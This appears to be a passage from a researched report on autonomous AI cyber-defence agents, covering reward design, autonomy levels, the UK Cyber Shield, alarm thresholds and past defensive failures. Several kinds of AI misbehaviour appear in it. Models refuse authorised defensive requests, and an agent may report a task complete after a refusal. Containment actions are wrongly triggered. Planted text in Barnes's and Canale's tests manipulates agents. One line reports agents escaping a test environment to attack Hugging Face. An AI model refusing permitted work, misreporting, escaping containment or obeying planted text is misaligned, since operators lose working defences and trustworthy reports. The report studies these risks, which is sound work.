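Restoring the laptop is clearly better if there is an intruder. But if the cause is the backup program, an agent that restores the laptop at step 3 finishes with −0.6, which is 1.1 points less than the +0.5 it would get by leaving the laptop alone.

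The agent has to choose a response while it is uncertain whether the laptop is compromised. Let p be the probability that it is, and n the number of steps left, including the current one. Leaving the laptop alone loses 2pn points on average, so restoring it is worthwhile only if 2pn > 1.1, or p > 0.55/n. (This ignores discounting and the possibility of waiting for more evidence.) At step 3, with three steps left, the agent should restore the laptop if p is above about 18%.

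Suppose the designer raises the penalty for restoring from 1 point to 5. The threshold at step 3 rises to 85%, and at the last step the agent should never restore the laptop, even if it is certain of an intruder. The penalty now acts as a stopping limit, although nobody wrote a rule about when to stop. The threshold also depends on how many steps remain. With the original penalty, it is 55% at the last step but only 5.5% when ten steps remain. Real networks do not shut down after a fixed number of steps, so this difference comes from the simulator rather than from a security need.

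#### When penalties do not produce restraint

Experiments suggest that these hidden limits are also unreliable. Bates and colleagues trained agents in a corrected and faster version of CAGE 2, using two sets of rewards. CAGE's default rewards penalise disruptive actions. The alternative gave +1 at each step when no machine was compromised and the attacker was still confined to the users' part of the network, and it penalised no actions. They trained 25 agents on each set of rewards and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

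The agents without penalties restored machines an average of 66 times per episode, against 86 for the agents with CAGE's default rewards, even though the default rewards penalise restoring. This is probably because the agents without penalties acted earlier in the attack. They mostly restored users' machines, which confined the attacker to them, whereas the default agents mostly restored the company's servers after the attacker had already reached them. An agent can therefore take a penalised action often if it keeps getting into situations that require it.

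The results reported by Bates and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that simple rewards lead to safer agents that use disruptive actions sparingly. The attacker disrupted the critical operational server 0.28 times per episode against agents with simple rewards, but only 0.03 times against the default agents. In the worst 5% of cases, agents with simple rewards also left more machines compromised, an average of about 3.1, compared with 2.0 for the default agents. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, agents with simple rewards restored a machine at every step, which would constantly disrupt a real network.

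An agent will still take a penalized action whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty takes away. Designers who want a firm limit can remove the action from the agent's choices. Hicks and colleagues recommend this technique, called masking, for actions that are invalid in a given state. It could also exclude actions that are possible but forbidden.

#### Why simulated skill transfers poorly

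*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* came from an online workshop in November 2025, where 25 specialists from universities, industry and government discussed what makes a good training environment. It offers expert advice rather than experimental results, but its contributors have built and used many of these simulators. They divide the difference between simulation and reality into two parts.

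The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including the people who use it. Many simulators contain an attacker that always follows the same strategy, so the agent learns to beat that strategy and may fail against another. If the simulation has no ordinary users trying to work, the agent may learn to stop attacks in ways that would also stop people in a real office from working.

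The modelling gap arises when designers turn events on the network into observations, actions and rewards. Some simulators give the agent what the participants called "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines, which no real detector can provide reliably. In many simulators the attacker and defender also take turns, and every action lasts one step. Real attackers can act at any time, and some stay hidden in a network for months or years before they strike.

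Bates and colleagues measured how much the order of turns matters in the Yawning Titan simulator. Agents trained on complex rewards with many penalties allowed an average of 5.7 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first and 13.2 when the order was random. They also found that a simulator can miss a compromise if the agent repairs it within the same step, so the usual scores may make an agent look better than it is.

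Even moving an agent from one simulator to another can be hard. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) report in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* that one agent's success rate fell from 99.1% to 47.4% when they moved it to a second simulator without retraining. That agent was an attacker, but defensive agents learn the same way and are likely to have similar difficulties. However, Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence research programme that moved an agent from a simulator to a system with real hardware, with some success, after a great deal of engineering.

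They advise defining the real problem before building anything, starting with a small version of it, and checking the simulator against real software early. They also want researchers to report which machines were attacked and what the agent did, because a high reward doesn't by itself show that the agent responded well to the attack.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent receives the alert, the relevant logs and a description of its tools as text. The model proposes an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text, until the model indicates that the task is finished. Unlike an agent limited to a few bits of information about each machine, a language-model agent could read the laptop's installation records and recognise the name of the backup program. It can also explain its decisions in words, though a fluent explanation does not prove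 that the decision was right. Language models sometimes flag threats that do not exist or miss real ones.

DARPA's later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, held its final in 2025. Competitors combined language models with older methods of program analysis, and worked on widely used open-source software instead of programs written for the contest. Like Mayhem, their systems repaired flaws and did not fight intruders.

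Researchers have also tried using language models to defend networks, though often without checking whether the response stopped the attack. Frydman and colleagues list several examples from 2025. One system, AgentNIRS, wrote firewall rules in response to intrusion alerts, and its developers evaluated it on a dataset. Another, CyberAlly, suggested responses on a live practice network but left people to carry them out.

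#### COHORT: repeating the attack

COHORT, a system built by Frydman and colleagues, tests each response by running the same attack again. It uses a copy of a company network that runs real firewall, switch and router software. After a scripted attack, a language model acting as "suggester" reads the attack report and proposes a defence. An "implementer" turns the proposal into commands, and a "critic" reviews them and can ask for changes. A "judge" then repeats the attack on the modified network. The defence counts as a success if the attack completes a smaller share of its steps and the affected machine can still reach another machine on the local network and a website.

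The researchers tested this on three networks against four attacks, including ransomware and data theft. They made 1,782 attempts in all, using the model GPT-5.4 mini in every role.

| Arrangement | Successful defences | Attempts that preserved connections |
|---|---|---|
| One agent doing all the work | 10.7% | 92.0% |
| Separate roles, critic's advice not used | 38.6% | 94.3% |
| Separate roles, critic's advice used | 46.7% | 88.0% |

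Dividing the work among several roles clearly helped. With the full team, 98% of runs produced at least one successful defence, and each attempt took about two minutes and cost $0.47. The critic's advice made the defences more effective but roughly doubled the share that broke legitimate connections, from 5.7% to 12%, so adding a second model to review an agent's work does not necessarily restrain the agent.

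Success also depended heavily on the type of defence. Measures on the attacked machine itself, such as removing a user's permission to run certain programs, often worked. Firewall and other network filtering rules succeeded in only 5.8% of attempts. Many of these rules looked correct, but the agents had put them at the wrong point in the network or in the wrong order. The critic could not detect these errors from the text of the commands, and they appeared only when the attack ran again.

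The bar for these success rates was low, because a defence could succeed by blocking a single step of the attack. Two connection tests are also weak evidence of whether people could still do their jobs. The attacker followed a script and never adapted, and the researchers did not compare COHORT with human experts. They use it only on a copy of the network, and engineers review the results before anyone applies them to the real one. That precaution seems sensible for a system whose attempts fail more often than they succeed. It also makes COHORT better suited to preparing for the next attack than to stopping one already under way.

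#### Models that refuse to help

An agent may also stop because its model refuses the task. AI companies train their models to refuse requests that could help criminals, but defenders have to discuss the same malware and weaknesses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all of the requests came from defenders in an authorised event.

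The models refused most often where their help would have been most useful. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a system harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. They also refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of permission, against 11.6% of those that didn't. This might only mean that students mentioned their role when asking for something sensitive. To check, Campbell and colleagues removed the signs of permission from the same requests and tried again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate claims of permission with attempts to trick them, which is reasonable because a criminal can make the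 same claims.

The researchers regard their refusal rates as upper bounds because their method overcounted refusals. They searched for typical phrases, and in a sample of 200 answers this counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The three models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

Campbell and colleagues studied conversations with people, but they expect refusals to cause more trouble in autonomous agents. A student whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the work by hand. An agent's standing instructions are likely to include a statement that it is authorised to defend the network, and statements of this kind made refusals more common. If the model refuses halfway through a response, the agent may leave the machine exposed and still report that the task is complete. In effect, the refusal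 is a stopping limit that the defender did not choose and may not know about. An operator can pass the task to another model or to a person, but only if the agent reports the refusal.

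## How much may deployed agents do without approval today?

Most of the agents described so far worked in simulators, contests or copies of networks. On live networks, security software has acted without approval for decades, though mostly in small ways. Firewalls block traffic, and antivirus programs quarantine files by moving them where they cannot run. Many products can also isolate a laptop or disable an account automatically, usually if the customer has switched that function on, so two companies with the same product may give it very different powers.

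The newer products built on language models mostly advise people. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot, Exabeam Copilot and Cymulate AI Copilot, which help analysts sort suspicious emails, study threats and respond to incidents. In *Don't Anoint the Agents* (2026), the security blogger Rod Trent describes similar work, writing that agents can compare signals from email, cloud and identity systems in seconds and draft an investigation. Such a product might recommend leaving the accounts laptop alone, but an analyst would decide.

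Lazer and colleagues also describe agents that can start containment in near real time, but this description doesn't show how many companies allow it.

### Four levels of authority

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, classify language-model agents by how much they may do without a person's approval. Applied to the accounts laptop, their four levels might look like this:

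| Level | What the agent may do | With the accounts laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommend only | Reports a possible theft and suggests isolating the laptop |
| 1 | Assist a human operator | Collects the logs and prepares the command for an analyst to run |
| 2 | Carry out parts of the work alone, with approval at critical points | Blocks the unfamiliar server, but asks before isolating the laptop |
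| 3 | Plan and act from start to finish with little or no human intervention | Investigates, isolates the laptop and later restores it |

A survey of 274 papers on agents and security found that offensive agents are more autonomous than defensive ones, which often have to wait for human approval. The levels of autonomy measure what an agent is allowed to do, not how capable it is, since the same language model can run a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent. The gap therefore reflects what designers have been willing to let models do, and is not evidence that models are worse at defence.

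Shahriar and colleagues also found that most security applications concentrate on tasks with immediate, checkable feedback. For attackers, these are finding and exploiting weaknesses; for defenders, they are detecting attacks and repairing the damage. An attacker usually learns at once whether a break-in worked, but a defender who isolates a laptop may need days to find out whether an intruder was on it.

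The survey covers published research, so it is only indirect evidence about the products that companies run. Researchers also disagree on the levels. Lazer and colleagues use five, and their Level 2 covers any system that uses tools according to preset logic, whether or not a person approves its actions. Buyers can learn little from a vendor's claim to have built a "Level 3" agent unless they know which scale the vendor is using.

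Official advice is cautious about the upper levels of autonomy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint government guidance published in May 2026, presents agents as a way to automate tasks that are repetitive, well-defined and low-risk, and isolating a hospital server during an attack is none of these.

### Britain's plans for a Cyber Shield

Britain's defence ministry funded a four-year research programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, to develop more independent agents for protecting military systems. The programme's public products include Yawning Titan, the simulator whose arbitrary rewards Bates and colleagues criticised, and a later simulator called PrimAITE. Researchers use both to train and compare agents, but neither is itself an agent ready for military use.

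A much larger civilian plan followed in 2026. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the country on cyber security and is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. On 7 July it published an outline of Cyber Shield, a national defence system built on AI agents. "Red" agents would probe networks for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* and Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) set out the six things the system would need:

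- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to working systems in real time
- federated agents, which different organisations control but which can communicate securely
- automatic discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, at a scale people could not manage
- shared information, so that an attack on one organisation helps others to detect and contain it
- automatic scanning of important British internet addresses for exposed weaknesses
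- automatic national measures, such as blocking domains known to be malicious

The NCSC's main answer to who would be in charge is federated control, in which each organisation would run the agents on its own network, within limits set by the owner, a government body or a regulator. But the NCSC also wants agents that can "run national-level operations on behalf of the country", according to The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*. These two aims could conflict. For example, if a national measure blocked a domain that one hospital depends on, somebody would have to decide whether the hospital could unblock it.

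The Record reports that Britain already has automated scanning in some form but no fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities. Mayhem and its successors did repair software by themselves, but in contests, where a bad repair lost points rather than causing a power cut. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions of its planned agents need significant progress in research. The agents would begin by identifying weaknesses and only later move towards repairing them automatically, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*.

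The July outline had no timetable, though The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) had reported in May that GCHQ hoped to have the system running within five years. The NCSC's annual review for 2026 still described Cyber Shield as a programme "to build" agentic detection, analysis and response.

#### What practitioners doubted

Many security specialists welcomed the aim but doubted that organisations were ready for it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs made the sharpest criticism, quoted in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026). Krell cited a finding by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, that nearly a third of government IT is legacy technology. Half the vulnerable systems had no fully funded plan to repair them. Krell also cited a government-commissioned study of the routers and switches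 that connect office networks to industrial equipment. These devices often go without security updates because neither the office team nor the industrial team believes it owns them. Krell argued that an agent could not fix systems that nobody had recorded.

Others doubted that Cyber Shield addressed the right problem. Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) at CybaVerse, told Computer Weekly that weak passwords, poor monitoring and misconfigured systems are common causes of breaches. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked what would happen to the results of a national scan, since finding more weaknesses achieves little if nobody acts on them.

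These critics work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in which problems get attention. Their argument about neglected basics is still sound, but it shows that Cyber Shield would be insufficient, not useless. SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026) points out that these everyday problems already have solutions, even where organisations haven't adopted them. Cyber Shield is meant for future attacks that have no solution yet.

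Seemant Sehgal, the founder of BreachLock, told Lagonsin that the key question is whether autonomous repair will work in live infrastructure as it does in controlled tests. Simulator results give little reason for confidence, since agents there can fail when something as minor as the order of turns changes.

### The argument from speed

The NCSC wants such agents mainly because attacks are getting faster. It said in July that tasks such as vulnerability discovery and reconnaissance (studying a target beforehand) once took attackers weeks but can now take minutes. This leaves defenders less time to detect and contain an attack.

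Both usually happen before the attacker has entered the network. Faster reconnaissance is therefore a good reason to repair weaknesses sooner, but a weaker reason to let an agent isolate machines without approval. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, includes system hardening and better threat detection among the best uses of AI in defence, and neither requires giving an agent that permission.

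Measurements from real intrusions are more relevant, and *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites two. At one company, investigators from Unit 42, a security research group, estimated that an AI-assisted attacker had done about two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the attacker worked at least eight times as fast as a human would have. In the other intrusion, OpenAI agents that had got out of a test environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds.

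If an analyst takes 15 minutes to approve a response, attacking agents working at the Hugging Face rate would carry out about 40 more actions in that time. Those actions may not bring them much closer to their goal, because an agent can easily try thousands of approaches and abandon the ones that fail. Fifteen minutes is also only 2.5% of a ten-hour intrusion. The delay matters far more if the alert arrives on Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday morning, because the attacker could complete several such intrusions over the weekend.

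The case for automatic containment on grounds of speed is therefore strong when nobody is on duty and weaker when an analyst is ready to decide. But averages hide sudden bursts, and an attacker about to encrypt a company's files may do most of the damage within those 15 minutes. Security staff are also scarce. Lazer and colleagues put the worldwide shortage at nearly four million, and an analyst with hundreds of requests waiting cannot give each of them 15 minutes.

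It is less clear how common such fast attacks are. In July the NCSC said it had not yet seen an attack on real-world systems that was fully autonomous from start to finish. That assessment soon looked out of date. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. By December Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was warning in a post of a "major step change" in AI's offensive abilities.

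Yet Martin also reported in September that attacks had not risen on a scale comparable to the record number of software patches companies were issuing. The argument from speed depends on a few well-documented intrusions and on rapid progress in what models can do. Those are good reasons to prepare for faster attacks, but a company cannot use them to estimate how often its own analysts will be too slow.

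### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

The fullest official argument for keeping approval also came from the NCSC, two months after it announced Cyber Shield. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote a blog post called *One does not simply defend agentically*. It opens with a maxim, which Chismon credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face only technical problems and defenders only political ones.

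Chismon first argues, as Martin reports it, that automated tools do well when they get clear feedback. Attackers get it when an exploit gives them access or their malware contacts its controller, but defensive work often has no clear point at which it has succeeded.

The second difference is the consequences of failure. An attack that fails may achieve nothing, and the attacker can try another. A defender acts on the organisation's live systems, so a faulty patch can take down the VPN, the connection that staff use to work remotely, and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. He writes that some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's IT and a defensive mistake that does the same.

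Heaton (2026), a technology consultant, explains in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* why these problems are political. A company may need money to replace an old server, or a time when it can interrupt work to install updates. It may want to change a firewall when nobody is certain what the change will break. An AI product can recommend any of these steps, but it cannot approve the budget or take the blame. Heaton adds that a director could often settle such matters in an afternoon.

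The argument about feedback is only partly right. Defenders can sometimes test whether they have stopped an attack, as COHORT does by repeating it, but it is much harder to test whether everyone can still work. An agent may therefore get good feedback about security but poor feedback about disruption, which would tend to make it too aggressive.

The point about the consequences of failure is stronger, although it doesn't apply equally to every attacker. A spy who sets off an alarm may lose access that took months to gain. But a criminal who tries thousands of companies can tolerate failing at most of them, while no hospital can tolerate that rate of failure in its own systems.

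The conclusion about approval goes further than these two points support. Someone can answer for an action without having approved it at the time, just as a company answers for its firewall although nobody approves each blocked connection. This is McFarland's idea of control applied in advance. Trent, who sees real benefits in defensive agents, similarly says organisations should give agents an identity, boundaries and an accountable person before giving them authority. A manager could decide beforehand that the agent may isolate any sales laptop at night, and take responsibility for the consequences. Making that decision would be slow and political, but the agent could then respond quickly without waiting for approval.

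Advance approval works only if the manager can foresee roughly what the agent will do and what the consequences will be. Chismon's post lists five factors for judging the risk of automation: its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the action is and whether someone can reverse it. Blowers, Harney and Wehner had used the first two to assess agents in 2018. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. Heaton describes the safe starting point as a tool that advises a person, covers a limited set of systems and makes mistakes that are easy to undo.

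The five considerations can conflict. Blocking a known malicious domain across the country is fairly predictable, and someone can unblock it in moments. But its reach is enormous, and so is its impact if the domain also hosts a service that hospitals use. By this test, such blocking could be among the riskier parts of Cyber Shield, even though it is one of the simpler ones.

Chismon's post is consistent with the plan for Cyber Shield, since the NCSC never claimed to have solved these problems. He acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book. Chismon wrote that, in the meantime, organisations "cannot risk just waiting for agentic defence to roll in and protect them".

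The hardest cases are those where both arguments are strong. Suppose an agent detects that someone may have stolen an administrator's account. A thief with that account could reach most of the network within minutes, so waiting for approval is dangerous. But if the alarm is false, disabling the account locks out the person who could fix the mistake.

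## When does an automatic response do more harm than the attack?

Whether to disable an administrator's account depends partly on how likely the alarm is to be right. That likelihood is often far lower than the detector's accuracy suggests, because attacks are much rarer than harmless activity.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses a medical test to explain the base-rate fallacy. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. The share of people who have the disease is the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy.

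### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

The same thing happens on a network. Suppose a company records a million events a day, of which ten are hostile, and its detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A detector with those error rates would sound very accurate.

| | Hostile events | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 9.9 | about 1,000 |
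| Detector stays silent | 0.1 | about 998,990 |
| **Total** | **10** | **999,990** |

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

P(attack | alarm) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Catching every attack would hardly change this figure, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%. Axelsson concludes that a detector's usefulness depends mainly on suppressing false alarms, and much less on recognising attacks.

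Axelsson gives the example of a small office with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson infers from studies of power stations and paper mills that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. But an agent would keep responding in the same way, however many of its alarms had been false.

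Axelsson expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more data. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found it was still serious in a simulated network modelled on Google's published designs. Signatures found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found 1%. Combining weak signals about linked people, accounts and machines worked far better, and one such method found 65% of the attacks with at most one false positive a day.

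That result is a best case, because the simulation recorded everything the detectors needed. On a set of real login records, Canale's methods found almost nothing within the permitted number of false alarms. Even in the simulation, a complete system detected only 17% of attacks of kinds that Canale had excluded when tuning it.

A language model can screen the alarms. In Canale's tests, it dismissed 90% of the false positives but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. At the invented company, those rates would leave about 100 false alarms and six real ones a day, so about 6% of the alarms would be real. But the company would miss about four attacks a day instead of one every ten days.

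### The threshold for acting

Whether a 1% chance is enough depends on what the response costs. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, B the benefit of responding if it is, and C the cost of responding if it is not. B is the loss that the response prevents, minus any disruption it causes along the way. On average, responding gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

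which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The simulated agent's threshold for restoring the accounts laptop followed the same rule, with points in place of money.

Suppose that isolating a machine in time saves £500,000, and that the cost of a mistake depends on the machine. These figures are invented too.

| Machine | Cost of a mistake (C) | Isolate if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | £20,000 | about 4% |
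| Vital server | £2,000,000 | 80% |

At the invented company, a single alarm has a 1% chance of being real, which is too low to justify isolating even the laptop. If an agent isolated a laptop after every alarm, it would prevent about £5 million of losses a day but cause about £20 million. One alarm justifies only responses that cost less than about £5,000 when they are mistaken, such as recording more detail or briefly blocking an unfamiliar address.

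Kang and colleagues suggest that an agent should need two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates a critical server. If a second detector has the same error rates as the first, makes unrelated errors, and also flags the event, the probability of a real attack rises from 1% to 91%, which is high enough to justify isolating the server.

Detectors' errors are often related, though. In the invented incident behind that suggestion, an agent isolates a server because it is renaming huge numbers of files, as ransomware does, but the files are part of an approved migration. The migration would probably also trigger a second detector that watched for sudden changes to files, which would raise the agent's confidence without giving it better evidence of an attack.

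### What the rule leaves out

Applying the rule requires a value for p, the probability that an alarm is real, which depends on how often hostile events occur. Nobody knows that base rate, and Axelsson had to guess it. If the company has 100 hostile events a day instead of ten, about 9% of its alarms are real and isolating the laptop is worthwhile. If it has one, only about 0.1% are real.

The base rate of attacks also changes from hour to hour. It rises during a confirmed intrusion, while harmless oddities become more common during maintenance. Kang and colleagues imagine a case in which clocks drift apart after maintenance and one-time login codes stop working. An agent treats the failed logins as an attack and cancels credentials across the whole organisation.

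*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether language models hold back when they should. In each of 40 simulated incidents, an agent read logs, alerts and emails while an attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. The agent could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 acted earliest, on average at about the fourth of 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh and took wrong actions in the fewest incidents. The models checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions.

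The benchmark penalizes such mistakes lightly. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, with a cap on the total penalty. By the threshold rule, acting raises the expected score whenever p is above one third, and wrong actions lose no more points once the cap is reached. The owner of a vital server would want far more caution. Newer models may do better. Every incident contained a real attack, so the results do not show how often these agents would act when there was none.

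Another omission is delay. The rule compares acting now with never acting, but an agent can often wait for more evidence. Suppose p is 50% and an analyst can settle the matter in 15 minutes, during which a real attack does £100,000 of damage. The average gain from each choice, compared with doing nothing, is then:

| Machine | Isolate now | Wait for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | £240,000 | £200,000 |
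| Vital server | −£750,000 | £200,000 |

The agent should isolate the laptop at once and wait before acting on the server. Waiting gains nothing if the attack would do all its damage within those 15 minutes, but isolating the server immediately would still be expected to do more harm than good. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* develops this idea into waiting-time policies, a middle course between acting on every alarm, which is costly, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless.

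The rule also assumes that each decision stands alone and that the response works. Real failures have broken both assumptions.

### McAfee's false positive, 2010

On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent its corporate customers an update that caused its antivirus program to misidentify svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs, as a virus. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* reports that on computers running one version of Windows XP, the program blocked and quarantined the file, and the computer shut down. Many computers then restarted over and over. Because there was no virus, the response harmed these computers without protecting them from anything.

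The Independent reported at the time that the McAfee update hit 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, and 2,500 of 6,000 at a hospital in Syracuse, New York. IOL's *Anti-virus program causes global havoc* reported that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas. McAfee could not say how many computers were affected in total. In *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*, Svensson inferred from online posts that the number was in the thousands, and perhaps the hundreds of thousands.

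Losing many computers at once does more harm than the individual losses added together. A hospital can manage without one computer, but not without a third of them. A single faulty signature can make thousands of copies of a program take the same wrong action at once, so a calculation that treats every alarm separately understates the harm.

The mistake was also hard to undo. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* notes that the tool administrators used to distribute updates appeared to have spread the faulty one faster. They could not use it to send out the repair, because the quarantine, normally one of the easiest responses to reverse, had cut the affected computers off from the network.

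Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reported that McAfee blamed a recent change in its quality testing and later offered customers payments towards the clean-up. The threshold rule assumes that whoever chooses the response also suffers any harm it causes. A supplier that writes detection rules for thousands of organisations gets much of the blame for a missed virus, but its customers suffer most of the harm from a false positive.

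### CrowdStrike's faulty update, 2024

On 19 July 2024, a security company's update again disabled its customers' computers, but this time the software had not mistaken anything for an attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in its Falcon product. New detection rules required 21 pieces of information, but the program that applied them received only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, it read beyond the end of its data and crashed Windows. Earlier tests had not revealed the fault because they accepted any value in the 21st field.

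CrowdStrike's faulty update was available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, which would have exposed the fault on a few computers first. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates.

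Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospital systems over the internet to detect ransomware attacks when the CrowdStrike outage happened. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals that day. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 were used directly in patient care, such as for viewing scans or monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. Someone had to repair each crashed computer by hand. The scans measured lost services from the outside, so they cannot show whether patients were harmed.

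No threshold for p would have prevented this outage. The outage still matters to anyone deciding whether to install a defensive agent. Such an agent needs deep access to the computers it protects and frequent updates to keep up with attackers, so it can do harm even when it makes no mistaken responses.

### Failures since then

Eleven days later, on 30 July 2024, a real attack set off a harmful response. Attackers flooded Microsoft's Azure cloud service with traffic, and its automatic protection started as intended. The Stack quotes Microsoft's finding that an error in the defences "amplified the impact of the attack". The disruption lasted about eight hours by Microsoft's account, and SecurityWeek reports that it affected water utilities, courts and banks. Better detection would not have helped, because the alarm was correct (p was effectively 100%) but B turned out to be negative.

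In April 2025 one automatic precaution seems to have triggered another. Microsoft discovered that it had mistakenly recorded some customers' refresh tokens, codes that keep a person signed in, and cancelled them. Cybersecurity News' *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue Alerts to Protect Users* reports that on 20 April the cancellation produced false warnings that people's credentials might have leaked. Accounts at many organisations locked automatically. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* notes that the lockouts affected people who sign in without a password, among others, which suggested the warnings were false.

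The cancelled tokens may not explain every lockout. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes a lockout that the audit log linked to a new Microsoft component that revokes leaked credentials. It happened on 19 April, a day before the warnings described in Microsoft's explanation. The component had been added to the organisation's system about a minute before the lockout, so nobody there had a chance to decide what it should be allowed to do.

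A more recent outage, unrelated to security, shows how an automatic remedy can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes how, on 29 September 2026, a surge of requests left servers for its AI services in Sweden unable to reach their database. An automatic health check treated those servers as faulty and restarted them. Each restart left fewer servers to handle the load, so more of them failed the check. The outage lasted almost six hours, and service began to recover only when engineers changed the check. A defensive agent that isolated every overloaded machine during a flood of traffic could overload the remaining machines in the same way.

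Automation worked better the next day, in a separate Azure failure. Some gateways could not fetch their configuration, and after about half an hour they reverted to the last one known to work. This restored their connections more than three hours before engineers finished repairing the underlying fault. Each gateway already had the earlier configuration, so reverting put no extra load on the failing service.

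### When the attacker wants a response

An attacker who knows how an agent responds may only need to fake an attack to make the defender shut down its own service. The threshold rule offers little protection, because p comes from evidence that the attacker may be able to influence. A high threshold helps only if the evidence needed to reach it is hard to fake. The attacker's reward for a successful deception is roughly C, so the machines whose isolation would do the most harm are also the most tempting targets. If the agent can also strike back, the attacker may trick it into attacking a stranger's computer.

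Barnes expects attackers to plant text in the material an agent reads, to trick it into containing harmless systems. In the simulated incidents, obvious attempts to give the agents orders through planted text rarely worked, but when the text fitted its surroundings, the agents acted on details found only there 15% to 25% of the time. In the Azure flood, the defences made the attack worse, although Microsoft attributed this to its own error and not to any plan by the attackers.

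Making an agent slower to act does not solve the problem, because attackers can also trick it into ignoring real attacks. Canale found that a language model dismissed more real attacks when attackers planted plausible cover stories where it would read them. Setting fixed rules in advance for which alarms the model could dismiss worked better. Under those rules, an attacker who adapted to the system tried to conceal seven attacks, a small sample, and hid none of them. Similar rules can limit an agent's responses, for example by capping how many machines it may isolate without a person's approval.

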